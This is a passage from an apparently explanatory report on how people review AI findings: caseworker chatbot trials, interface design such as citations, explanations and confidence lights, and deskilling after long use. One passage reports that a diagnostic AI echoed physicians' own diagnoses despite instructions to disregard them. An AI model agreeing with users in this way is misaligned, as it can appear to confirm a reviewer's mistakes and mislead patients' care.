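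The child protection trials each tested one algorithm. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) examined how much a tool's accuracy matters by testing chatbots that were right from 53% to 100% of the time. The study recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits who help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment.

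A control group of 31 caseworkers answered the questions unaided. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, displayed letter by letter as if a chatbot were typing it. The researchers had prepared the suggestions in advance and had experts verify them, so they could control how many were wrong.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% |
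| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 points, a much larger gain than in the court study, so assistance clearly passes the first test. It clearly fails the second, because caseworkers would have scored at least 20 points higher if they had accepted every suggestion.

The average gain was 21 percentage points over an unaided score of 49%. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports an average improvement of 40%, which is roughly the same gain relative to the unaided score.

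Chatbots that gave more wrong suggestions helped less because those suggestions made caseworkers' answers worse. The researchers looked at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion. They classed each question as easy or hard by how well the control group had done on it. The last column shows the earlier break-even calculation applied to their results.

| Question | Unaided | After a correct suggestion | After a wrong suggestion | Accuracy needed for the chatbot to help |
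|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Unaided caseworkers did no better than guessing on hard questions, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. It could on easy questions, where a chatbot that was right 75% of the time would have made them less accurate. An agency could therefore benefit more from a mediocre chatbot by offering it only for questions that its staff usually get wrong.

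These break-even points are rough because there were only four easy questions, and the way the researchers sorted questions into easy and hard exaggerates the contrast. Some questions will have counted as easy because the few control caseworkers who saw them happened to do well, which makes the drop after a wrong suggestion look too steep. Others will have counted as hard because those caseworkers happened to do badly, which makes the gain on hard questions look too large.

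The trial also made the chatbot unusually convenient, since caseworkers didn't have to write a prompt or interpret a rambling answer. A real chatbot built for these caseworkers answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended. The questions were also chosen to be difficult, and caseworkers said that only about half resembled their daily work. A chatbot would probably help less in ordinary work.

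### When reviewers reject correct findings

The best chatbots did not help more because caseworkers relied on them too little. Even when every suggestion was correct, caseworkers got only 65% of the hard questions right, and on the rest they chose a different answer from the one suggested.

Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau" because caseworkers' accuracy levels off as the chatbot improves. They attribute the plateau to a lack of trust. But caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), and caseworkers reported following about 70% of its suggestions regardless of its quality.

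If people accept suggestions at a fixed rate, their accuracy falls further behind the tool's as the tool improves, even though they are no more suspicious of the better tool. Across the 35 questions, caseworkers were right 73% of the time after a correct suggestion and 19% of the time after a wrong one. If these rates held for every chatbot, caseworkers using one that was right half the time would be right 46% of the time, 4 points below the chatbot's own score. With a perfect chatbot, they would be right 73% of the time, 27 points below its score. The middle group had only 17 caseworkers, so it is hard to say whether accuracy leveled off or kept rising slowly.

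Encouraging caseworkers to trust the chatbot more would improve their decisions if the chatbot were very good, but harm them if it were poor. Caseworkers need some way to tell which suggestions are right. The researchers asked them not to use outside sources during the study, so they could not look up the relevant rule as they might at work. The researchers are now studying whether citations would improve accuracy.

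Other experts also reject good advice, including the clinicians studied by Choudhury and colleagues, whose more common mistake was accepting bad advice. If a hospital addressed only that mistake, for example by warning staff that the AI is often wrong, staff might reject more good advice.

People can also lose the benefit by not using the tool. *Helping the Helpers* reports that use of the chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles.

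But rejecting a tool's output isn't always under-reliance. The Colorado social workers often declined to investigate children with high scores, apparently for good reasons, because they had read the new report, which the algorithm didn't use. The caseworkers had no such advantage, since the suggestion addressed the exact question they had to answer. Before treating disagreement as a problem, an agency should check what information its reviewers have that the tool lacks.

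### When the comparison group improves too

The Colorado unemployment trial shows how easily an agency could credit a tool with a benefit that something else caused. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators draft follow-up questions for old claims, alternating between weeks with and without the AI tool. Quality assurance staff at the agency then compared pairs of drafts without knowing who or what had written them.

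The team preferred the tool's unedited drafts to the questions the agency had originally sent in 54% of comparisons, and preferred the original questions in 31%. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.1), but many agencies would take it as a reason to buy the tool. The team also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote unaided during the trial to the original questions, by 56% to 26%. Compared with these unaided drafts, the tool did not significantly improve quality or speed, saving an average of four seconds per claim.

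The adjudicators may have been more skilled than their colleagues, since the agency did not choose them at random. They also had no backlog to clear, and they knew that someone would evaluate their work. The researchers think the tool might help more when an agency is overwhelmed and has to hire inexperienced staff, but the trial didn't test this.

Two adjudicators said the tool often helped them find new topics to ask about, and the quality assurance team strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Without the tool, their drafts were weaker than their colleagues'. This suggests the tool could make the quality of questions more consistent, but the researchers grouped these two together based on a survey after the trial. Confirming the result would require a new trial with less experienced adjudicators identified in advance.

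### Which tasks gain most

Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistance is most promising where people can check an answer faster than they can find one. Payment dates are a good example, because a reviewer may have to search dozens of pages to find one but can check it with one click and a glance at the highlighted line.

Their results mostly support the idea. Students saved the most time, 30% to 34%, on the four requirements that involve searching several pages for a particular fact. They saved only 7% when checking the debtor's agreement, which is usually in one predictable place. They saved 18% when tracing the owners of the debt, where they still had to reason through each sale after the assistant had found the documents.

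The unemployment trial is consistent with this too. To check a set of follow-up questions, an adjudicator has to work out what matters in the claim, which is most of the work of writing the questions herself. She can't check them by comparing them with a line in the file. Adjudicators said the tool was quick for simple claims, but that in complex ones editing took up the time they had saved. The code reviewers described earlier had the same experience when they received a complete list of problems and still had to understand each one.

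The explanation is less convincing for accuracy. The three requirements with the largest gains in the court study were also the three on which unaided students did worst. Unaided students were already right 97% of the time about the sworn declaration, so the assistant could save them time but hardly improve their answers. With only seven requirements, we can't separate the effect of easy checking from the effect of having more room to improve.

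The chatbot trial shows that assistance can improve accuracy a lot even when people can't easily check it. Caseworkers could not check anything, yet their accuracy rose by 27 points with the best chatbots, because they knew little about the questions and the chatbots' answers were accurate. But they failed to use many correct suggestions and were badly misled by wrong ones. The law students could open the source, and they scored about as well as the assistant or slightly better. The ability to check may therefore matter most for the second test, in which reviewers have to correct the tool's mistakes without discarding its correct findings. The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this.

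The child protection scores don't fit the idea, because a social worker can't check a prediction about the next two years against a document. If Grimon and Mills are right, the score helped by taking over part of the work, which left people more attention for the rest. An agency that considered only tools with easily checked findings would miss this kind of benefit.

A court can test the idea at little expense before it builds anything. It could time a few attorneys as they answer each checklist question from the file alone, then time others as they confirm or reject an answer that comes with a page reference. Some of the supplied answers should be wrong, so that attorneys have to check them. If confirming the payment date takes 15 seconds and finding it takes 60, an assistant could save time there. If tracing the owners of a debt takes about as long either way, the court would need a different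 reason to automate it, such as evidence that attorneys often get it wrong.

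## How the presentation of findings changes decisions

Reviewers may misuse even an accurate, easily checked finding because of how the screen presents it. Designers can add a link to the source, an explanation or a confidence score, or change when the finding appears and how much work it takes to reject. These changes usually cost less than a better model. Most aim to stop reviewers from accepting wrong findings, but the easiest way for reviewers to accept fewer wrong findings is to accept fewer findings overall, including correct ones.

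Suppose attorneys see 1,000 findings, of which 40 are wrong, and a designer tries two remedies. One is a general warning that the AI makes mistakes, and the other is a link to the right page. The results (invented here) might be:

| | Correct findings accepted | Wrong findings accepted | Correct findings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original screen | 90% | 50% (20 findings) | 96 |
| With the warning | 80% | 35% (14 findings) | 192 |
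| With the link | 90% | 35% (14 findings) | 96 |

The warning and the link each stop attorneys from accepting six wrong findings. But the warning makes attorneys warier of all findings, so they also reject 96 more correct ones. Only the link helps them tell correct findings from wrong ones, though the two remedies would look equally good in a study that measured only over-reliance.

### Citations to the source

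A citation can help reviewers tell correct findings from incorrect ones because it leads to evidence about a specific finding, but only if they open it. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants clicked on at least one of an AI system's sources only 22% to 28% of the time.

For *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) recruited 208 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw the verdict ("True" or "False"), the AI's certainty as a percentage and, on the same screen, two boxes that opened to show the evidence. They then chose to use the verdict or do more research. The AI was wrong on half the claims.

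All but three participants opened some of the evidence, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. Having the evidence one click away, in the same window, probably helped. But participants also had up to five minutes for each claim and nothing else to do. A Los Angeles attorney who has four minutes to check a dozen requirements might open far fewer citations, even on the same screen.

Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, so they could partly tell right from wrong verdicts. Because every participant had the evidence, the experiment can't show how much of this ability came from reading it.

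Opening a citation also doesn't help if the source is incomplete. Suppose the debt assistant gives the last payment date as December 4, 2022 and cites page 2 of the complaint. The attorney opens page 2, finds that date and accepts the finding. But an account statement on page 41 shows that the debtor stopped paying in 2019, so checking the citation has only made her more confident in a wrong finding. And when the tool misses a defect, there may be no citation to open.

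Evaluators can test for these problems by recording which citations reviewers open and by planting two kinds of errors in the findings. In some cases, the cited passage contradicts the finding. In others, the cited passage supports the finding, but another page contradicts it. If reviewers catch the first kind but not the second, they are reading the citations but relying on the tool to choose the right pages.

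### Explanations

An explanation gives the reviewer reasons for a finding, which she can compare with what she knows. But the finding and the explanation usually come from the same reading of the file. If the debt assistant mistakes the date the lender wrote off the debt for the date of the last payment, it may explain that the debtor last paid in 2022 and that the claim is therefore within the four-year limit. The logic is sound, so a reviewer who checks only the logic will accept the finding more readily than if she had seen the date alone.

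In the fact-checking experiment, one group saw no explanation, another read why the AI had reached its verdict, and the last read why it was more or less certain:

| | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 73% | 36% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |

The differences in the use of verdicts were not statistically significant. Applying the formula for d′ to these averages gives about 1.0 in every group, so there is no sign that either kind of explanation improved discrimination.

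People who got an explanation opened less of the evidence. They may have saved time by reading a good summary, and their decisions were no worse. This would be risky with a tool whose explanations leave out important facts, since fewer people would check the source. Some participants found explanations useful for spotting faulty reasoning, particularly when an explanation did not match the evidence beside it.

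Research in medicine points to a similar risk. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI. They found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in a tool, but may also lead them to trust its incorrect recommendations too much.

The form of the explanation may also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

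| Format | Gain in accuracy over the control group | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, "followed" means the radiologist chose its top diagnosis. Radiologists who read step-by-step reasoning followed nearly all the correct diagnoses and few of the wrong ones, while those who saw a list followed most of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that five named options can look like a complete set, so people stop considering others. This is consistent with the sepsis experiment described earlier, in which clinicians chose poor treatment plans far more often when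 those plans were on the list.

These results are weaker than they look, because the format also changed GPT-4's answers. Its top diagnosis was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with little or no explanation and 13 with the list. The last column therefore compares different cases, with only four to seven for each format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. It still did better when they analyzed all 20 cases and adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. To settle the question, researchers could write explanations in each format for the same diagnoses, including the same wrong ones.

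### Stated confidence and warnings

Reviewers could use a confidence score to decide which findings to check most carefully. But the score can improve discrimination only if it tends to be lower when the finding is wrong.

People respond to certainty scores even when the scores don't track accuracy. In the fact-checking experiment, participants used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50%, and 47% of those below. The researchers had chosen the claims so that the AI was right equally often at high and low certainty. Participants had no way of knowing this, and the score influenced which verdicts they used without helping them pick the correct ones. Before displaying a score, a court should check that it is well calibrated on the court's own cases.

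*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) is a second trial by the Pakistani researchers who tested flawed advice on AI-trained physicians. It used confidence scores as a nudge, a small change in how a choice appears that leaves people free to choose. The 72 physicians, also trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

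Half the trial's design was familiar: the control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw a nudge in two parts:

- **An overall accuracy figure.** This showed how well ChatGPT had done on standard medical tests, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes.
- **A rating and traffic light for each case.** Three language models rated their confidence in the recommendation, and their average determined the color.

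In the trial plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered, the traffic light was red if the average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if it reached 100%, and orange otherwise. The nudge's accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can only make physicians more or less willing to accept recommendations in general. The traffic light varies from case to case, so it could help them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

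Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is promising, but the trial's abstract gives only the average over all six cases, without separate results for wrong and correct advice. A gain of 15 points on cases with wrong advice and no change on cases with correct advice would produce roughly the same average, as would a gain of 20 points on the former and a loss of 5 on the latter. In the second situation, the nudge would do more harm than good with any tool that was wrong less than 20% of the time.

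Researchers also need to test the traffic light on a model's own mistakes, which other models may miss more easily than errors a person has inserted into a recommendation. When ChatGPT misreads an unusual case, other language models may misread it in the same way and rate its recommendation highly. One of the three raters in the plan was GPT-5.1, which could well give its own mistakes high ratings. A wrong recommendation with a green light might then be more dangerous than one with no light. Evaluators could collect the tool's real errors and count how many get a red light.

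### Findings before or after the reviewer's own answer

Another approach is to make people think before they can use the AI's answer, which researchers call cognitive forcing. In an early experiment, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) required crowdworkers to either make their own decision first, wait for the AI's suggestion or click to request it. These participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw an ordinary AI explanation, but they did no better overall than people who saw the AI's answer immediately. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

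We would expect this if cognitive forcing made people more reluctant to accept suggestions in general. The later clinical imaging experiment described above also found less reliance on wrong advice. Designers can also let the AI do only part of the work. De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that people performed better with either complete or partial AI suggestions.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own. The 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In the AI-first group, physicians entered the case into a customized version of GPT-4 and read its analysis before answering. In the physician-first group, they wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the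 system and reconsidered. The system could also produce a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% (the article gives both) |

Both orders were significantly better than working without AI. The 3-point difference between them was not significant (95% interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

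The group that relied more on the AI may have done better because the AI was better than the physicians. Radiologists in the ultrasound experiment also gained more when they saw the score from the start. If the AI had been worse than the physicians, deciding before they saw its output might have protected them. Everett and colleagues call their trial exploratory, and because they did not seed errors, it can't show whether either order helps physicians tell correct AI output from incorrect output.

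In the physician-first group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in about 36% of cases and fell in 8% after physicians consulted the AI. Some of these changes may come from taking a second look, because the "without AI" scores came from the same physicians' first answers.

Asking the physician to go first had an unexpected drawback. The AI was supposed to analyze the case independently, but it could see her answers. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of physician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. Language models tend to agree with the user, and this one was sometimes influenced by the physician's answers despite instructions to disregard them. The AI may therefore appear to confirm a physician's mistake.

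Developers can prevent this by having the AI analyze the case before the reviewer enters anything, then hiding the result until she has answered. The reviewer still has to spend time on her own answer, so it may make sense for a court to require one only on the questions where a mistake would be most serious, such as whether the debt is too old.

### The effort of making a correction

Rejecting a finding often takes more work than accepting it. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this extra work changes decisions. The researchers asked 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables and was asked, for example, whether a company's emissions in a certain category in 2020 were 533 tonnes. The researchers had chosen the figures by hand and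 modeled the wrong ones on errors that language models had made in the same task.

They varied three things:

| | One half of participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a figure | Clicked "Incorrect" | Clicked "Incorrect" and entered the right figure |
| First three figures | All correct | All wrong |
| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10% |

This is a factorial design. Three features with two options each make eight combinations, and the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of them. Each participant counts in all three comparisons, so the experiment needs far fewer people than three separate experiments would. A court could use the same design to test, for example, a citation link and a confidence score together.

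The researchers scored the last seven figures, four of which were wrong. Participants who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures than those who only had to click, so they accepted more wrong figures but also rejected fewer correct ones. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the other group, but this difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

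The extra work therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept findings, but not clearly worse at judging them. It may also have prevented some mistaken rejections, because someone who has to look for the right figure may find that the AI's was correct. But equally accurate reviewers can still cause different amounts of harm, depending on which mistakes they make. If accepting an expired debt is much worse than questioning a valid one, a court should be concerned about anything that makes acceptance easier than rejection.

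Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the findings and another correct those the first group rejects. In the Los Angeles court, an attorney could mark a defect with one click and leave a colleague to write it up, but the colleague would have to reread part of the file. Having the software draft the write-up as soon as the attorney marks the defect would take less time, though she would then have another AI draft to check.

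We don't know how well these results apply to experts. The crowdworkers earned £1.95 for the task and their mistakes harmed no one, while an attorney has professional duties and may have to defend her decision. She also has a heavier workload, and writing up a legal defect takes longer than typing a number. The experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the AI's figures helped or harmed participants overall.

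### Required justification

Agencies sometimes ask reviewers to give a written reason when they overrule the tool. This leaves a record that others can check, and it may discourage careless rejections. But if reviewers can accept a finding without giving a reason, the rule adds work only to rejecting it. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would accept more AI recommendations if rejecting them required extra documentation. Their experiment did not test this, but the effect of having to type a single number suggests that they might.

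Asking for a reason either way would remove the imbalance, but it would also slow the attorney down. If a reason takes 20 seconds to write and a case has 12 requirements, she needs another four minutes, which doubles the time she spends on the case. She might also start pasting the same sentence every time or copying the AI's explanation.

A lighter rule would apply only to the most serious requirements and have her select the passage that supports her decision to accept or reject the finding. This could help her tell correct findings from wrong ones, because she would have to look at the evidence. None of the experiments described here tested such a rule, so a court that wants one should first try it on closed cases that contain both correct and wrong findings. The rule would not add a real check if attorneys merely selected the passage the tool had already cited.

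### Attitudes, experience and bonuses

The same screen can affect people differently. Some participants in the greenhouse gas experiment had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Sceptics caught more of the wrong figures than people who liked AI and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

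These results don't show that sceptics make better reviewers. Because four of the seven scored figures were wrong, rejecting everything would have scored 57% and accepting everything 43%. With a tool that is wrong 5% of the time, a sceptic who rejects many correct findings could easily do worse than an enthusiast. The researchers also had attitude scores for only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants, and people who dislike AI may differ in other ways that affect their accuracy.

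Jackson and colleagues also found that clinicians' existing attitudes influence whether they accept a tool's advice, so this link has support from more than one setting. Experienced clinicians may gain less from AI than inexperienced ones, but the studies in the review had conflicting results on this. It was a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic, so we shouldn't read it as an estimate of how large any of these effects is. Jackson and colleagues recommend that researchers stop trying to increase trust in general and study how clinicians can trust advice only when it deserves it.

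Paying for accuracy made no meaningful difference in the greenhouse gas experiment. The bonus may have been too small, participants may have thought they had little chance of reaching the top 10%, or they may already have been trying their best. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start also did not treat the later figures differently.

Many of the mistakes came from a lack of knowledge, which a bonus can't fix. Participants caught 82% of errors such as two swapped digits in a figure, and about 77% of those where the AI had taken a figure from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required applying the reporting rules, they caught only 31%, even though every screen showed a summary of the rules.

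### Training

General training in AI has not been enough to protect reviewers from flawed advice. In the first Pakistani trial, flawed advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had taken a 20-hour AI course. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The content of training may matter more than its length. A reminder that AI makes mistakes applies to every finding, so it is likely to lower acceptance of correct and wrong findings alike. A specific lesson could help reviewers tell them apart. If attorneys learn that the debt assistant often confuses the write-off date with the date of the last payment, they know which findings to check and what to look for. The missed errors about reporting rules suggest that they also need to know the law well enough to see why the difference matters.

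A court could test whether teaching attorneys about a tool's known errors improves their reviews. Half the attorneys would spend an hour learning about those errors, and the other half would spend an hour on the general risks of AI. Both groups would then review the same findings, some with errors covered in the lesson on known errors, some with other errors and most with none. Including other errors would show whether attorneys taught to check payment dates, for example, pay less attention to everything else. The lesson will go out of date when developers fix one error and introduce another, so the court would have to revise it after each major update.

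## Effects of long use on reviewers

The Los Angeles experiment lasted four hours. In a typical trial among the 274 that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, each person made 28 decisions, a number a court attorney reaches in under two hours. People who use a tool every day for months may treat it differently. They may stop checking it because it has nearly always been right, or start dismissing its warnings because too many were false (alert fatigue). They may also learn where it tends to go wrong and use it better. If the tool does most of the searching, they may get worse at searching themselves, which matters when it breaks down or misses something.

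Only 51 of the 274 trials examined how a tool's effect changes with repeated use or what remains after people lose access to it.

### Four effects of the same tool

Suppose the court introduced the debt assistant six months ago, but only for some attorneys. Today it tests four groups on similar cases:

| Attorneys | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never used the assistant | 80% |
| Are using it today for the first time | 88% |
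| Have used it for six months and still have it | 84% |
| Used it for six months and lost it today | 75% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each of which compares two of these groups:

| Effect | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Long use against no use | 84 − 80 = +4 points |
| Immediate | First use against no use | 88 − 80 = +8 points |
| Habituation | Long use against first use | 84 − 88 = −4 points |
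| Skilling | Withdrawal after long use against no use | 75 − 80 = −5 points |

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. Here, 4 = 8 + (−4). The 88% cancels out because it is added once and subtracted once. A test that lasts an afternoon measures something close to the immediate effect, which in this example is twice the benefit the court eventually gets.

The skilling effect is separate because it concerns decisions made without the assistant. It is negative if attorneys have lost skill (deskilling) and positive if the assistant has taught them something they kept, such as where to look for payment records. With a loss of 5 points, the court's overall accuracy would still improve as long as the assistant was available for more than about 56% of cases, the share at which 84% accuracy with it and 75% without it average out to 80%. During a long outage,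 however, accuracy would be lower than if the court had never introduced the assistant.

All four groups need to be tested at the same time. If the court only compared the assistant's benefit in January with its benefit in July, it could mistake other changes for habituation. Suppose the assistant raised accuracy by 10 points on its first day and the global effect is now 4 points. If first-time users now gain only 8 points, then 2 of the 6 lost points must have some other cause, and the remaining 4 are due to habituation. The other cause may be that all the attorneys have become better at debt cases and need less help.

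When a tool helps at first and then helps less, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing findings only for the decisions where people benefit most. When a tool does harm at first and people then improve, they suggest practice before live cases or a simpler screen. But the court can't tell from a habituation effect of −4 points whether its attorneys now accept too many findings or too few. To find out, it could compare how often new and long-term users accept correct and wrong findings, and interview some of those users.

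### The stepped double wedge

To measure the four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. In an ordinary stepped wedge trial, people get the tool on staggered dates until everyone has it. The double version adds people who start with the tool and lose it on staggered dates, as well as some who always have it and some who never do. A random draw assigns each attorney to a group. A four-month trial would look like this:

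| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | No | No | No |
| Gains it in month 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gains it in month 3 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gains it in month 4 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loses it in month 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Loses it in month 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loses it in month 4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Always | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

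In month 3, the attorneys who have just gained the tool are first-time users, and those who have just lost it show what happens when it is taken away. The "always" group and the group that will lose the tool in month 4 are long-term users. The "never" group and the group that will gain it in month 4 have not used it yet. Comparing these groups gives all four effects for that month.

The design assumes one decision per period. But an attorney who gets the tool on the first of the month is no longer new to it by the thirtieth, so a court should score the first few days after each switch separately.

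The design needs many people, partly because the two groups that switched in month 2 contribute nothing to the month 3 comparisons, and more groups stop contributing as the trial goes on. In simulations where people followed the tool more and more over time, about 175 people were enough for the design to estimate the global effect better than a case-by-case trial if past use had a strong influence, but it needed more than 3,600 if the influence was weak.

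A court with 20 attorneys could run a simpler test in which ten use the assistant for six months and ten do not, and then all 20 decide the same closed cases. The long-term users would decide half the cases with the assistant and then the other half without it, and the others would start without it. This would also produce the four averages, but only for one date, and with so few people it would detect only large effects.

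### Why randomizing case by case can mislead

When a trial assigns the tool case by case, an attorney's unaided cases are a poor measure of how a court without the tool would perform, because she uses the tool on other cases in between.

In the example above, suppose each attorney has the assistant for half of her cases, and half as much exposure produces half as much change. After six months, her accuracy with the assistant is 86%, compared with 84% if she had used it for every case, because she is only half habituated. Her accuracy without it is 77.5%, compared with 80% if she had never used it, because she has lost some practice. The measured gain is 8.5 points, but giving everyone the assistant for every case would raise accuracy by only 4 points, from 80% to 84%.

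A trial can also understate the benefit of full use. Wang and Baiocchi studied three models in which people's response to a tool changes but their unaided skill does not. The trial understates the benefit if people gradually follow a good tool more often, or learn to tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. It overstates the benefit if people grow tired of wrong recommendations and start ignoring the tool. In a long trial, this overstatement is greatest when the tool is right 75% of the time, because a more accurate tool causes less fatigue and people lose less by ignoring a less accurate one.

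In all three models, running such a trial for longer increases the error in the average effect.

### Evidence on loss of skill

The main evidence that people lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI after endoscopists had begun using it regularly in others. The study covered four Polish centers between September 2021 and March 2022, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*.

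Sánchez reports that the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

This observational study had no comparison group of endoscopists working without AI over the same months, so the fall may be due to some other change, such as in the kind of patient who had a colonoscopy without AI. According to HMP Global Learning Network, endoscopists had 3.6 times the odds of finding an adenoma in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

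It is also unclear whether the endoscopists lost any skill. They may have been just as able to recognize an adenoma but have searched less carefully because they were used to the software's help. Romańczyk told the press that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance (Fortune, 2025). A lapse in attention might disappear within days of switching the software off, while a loss of skill would take longer to repair.

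Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested how endoscopists perform after AI assistance is withdrawn. Their Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often an endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

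| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it. Neither group's detection rate differed significantly before and after its use, so the trial found no loss of skill and no lasting gain. Individually, six endoscopists got worse, five got better and two stayed the same.

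Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, so any loss may be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians gained nothing from the software. If they had mostly ignored it, they would have had no reason to search less carefully.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced endoscopists in Norway, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. For the inexperienced group, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven endoscopists in that group also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

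Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that their unaided detection did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues note, however, that ordinary learning also complicates a study this long.

People who learn a job with AI may never learn to do it unaided. The early evidence is encouraging but thin. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues report that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study had only six endoscopists, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomized trials, concludes that AI helps trainees while they use it and calls their later unaided performance the priority question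 for research.

We can't assume that any of this applies to attorneys. Finding a polyp on a moving image requires constant attention, while checking a debt claim depends more on knowing the law and where to look in a file. An attorney might keep that knowledge for years without practice but lose the habit of opening the account statement.

### Learning from outcomes that contradict the tool

With long use, people have more chances to discover a tool's mistakes, because they can see how their cases turn out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians learn from such evidence. Across two experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. They chose whether to give each patient a new drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

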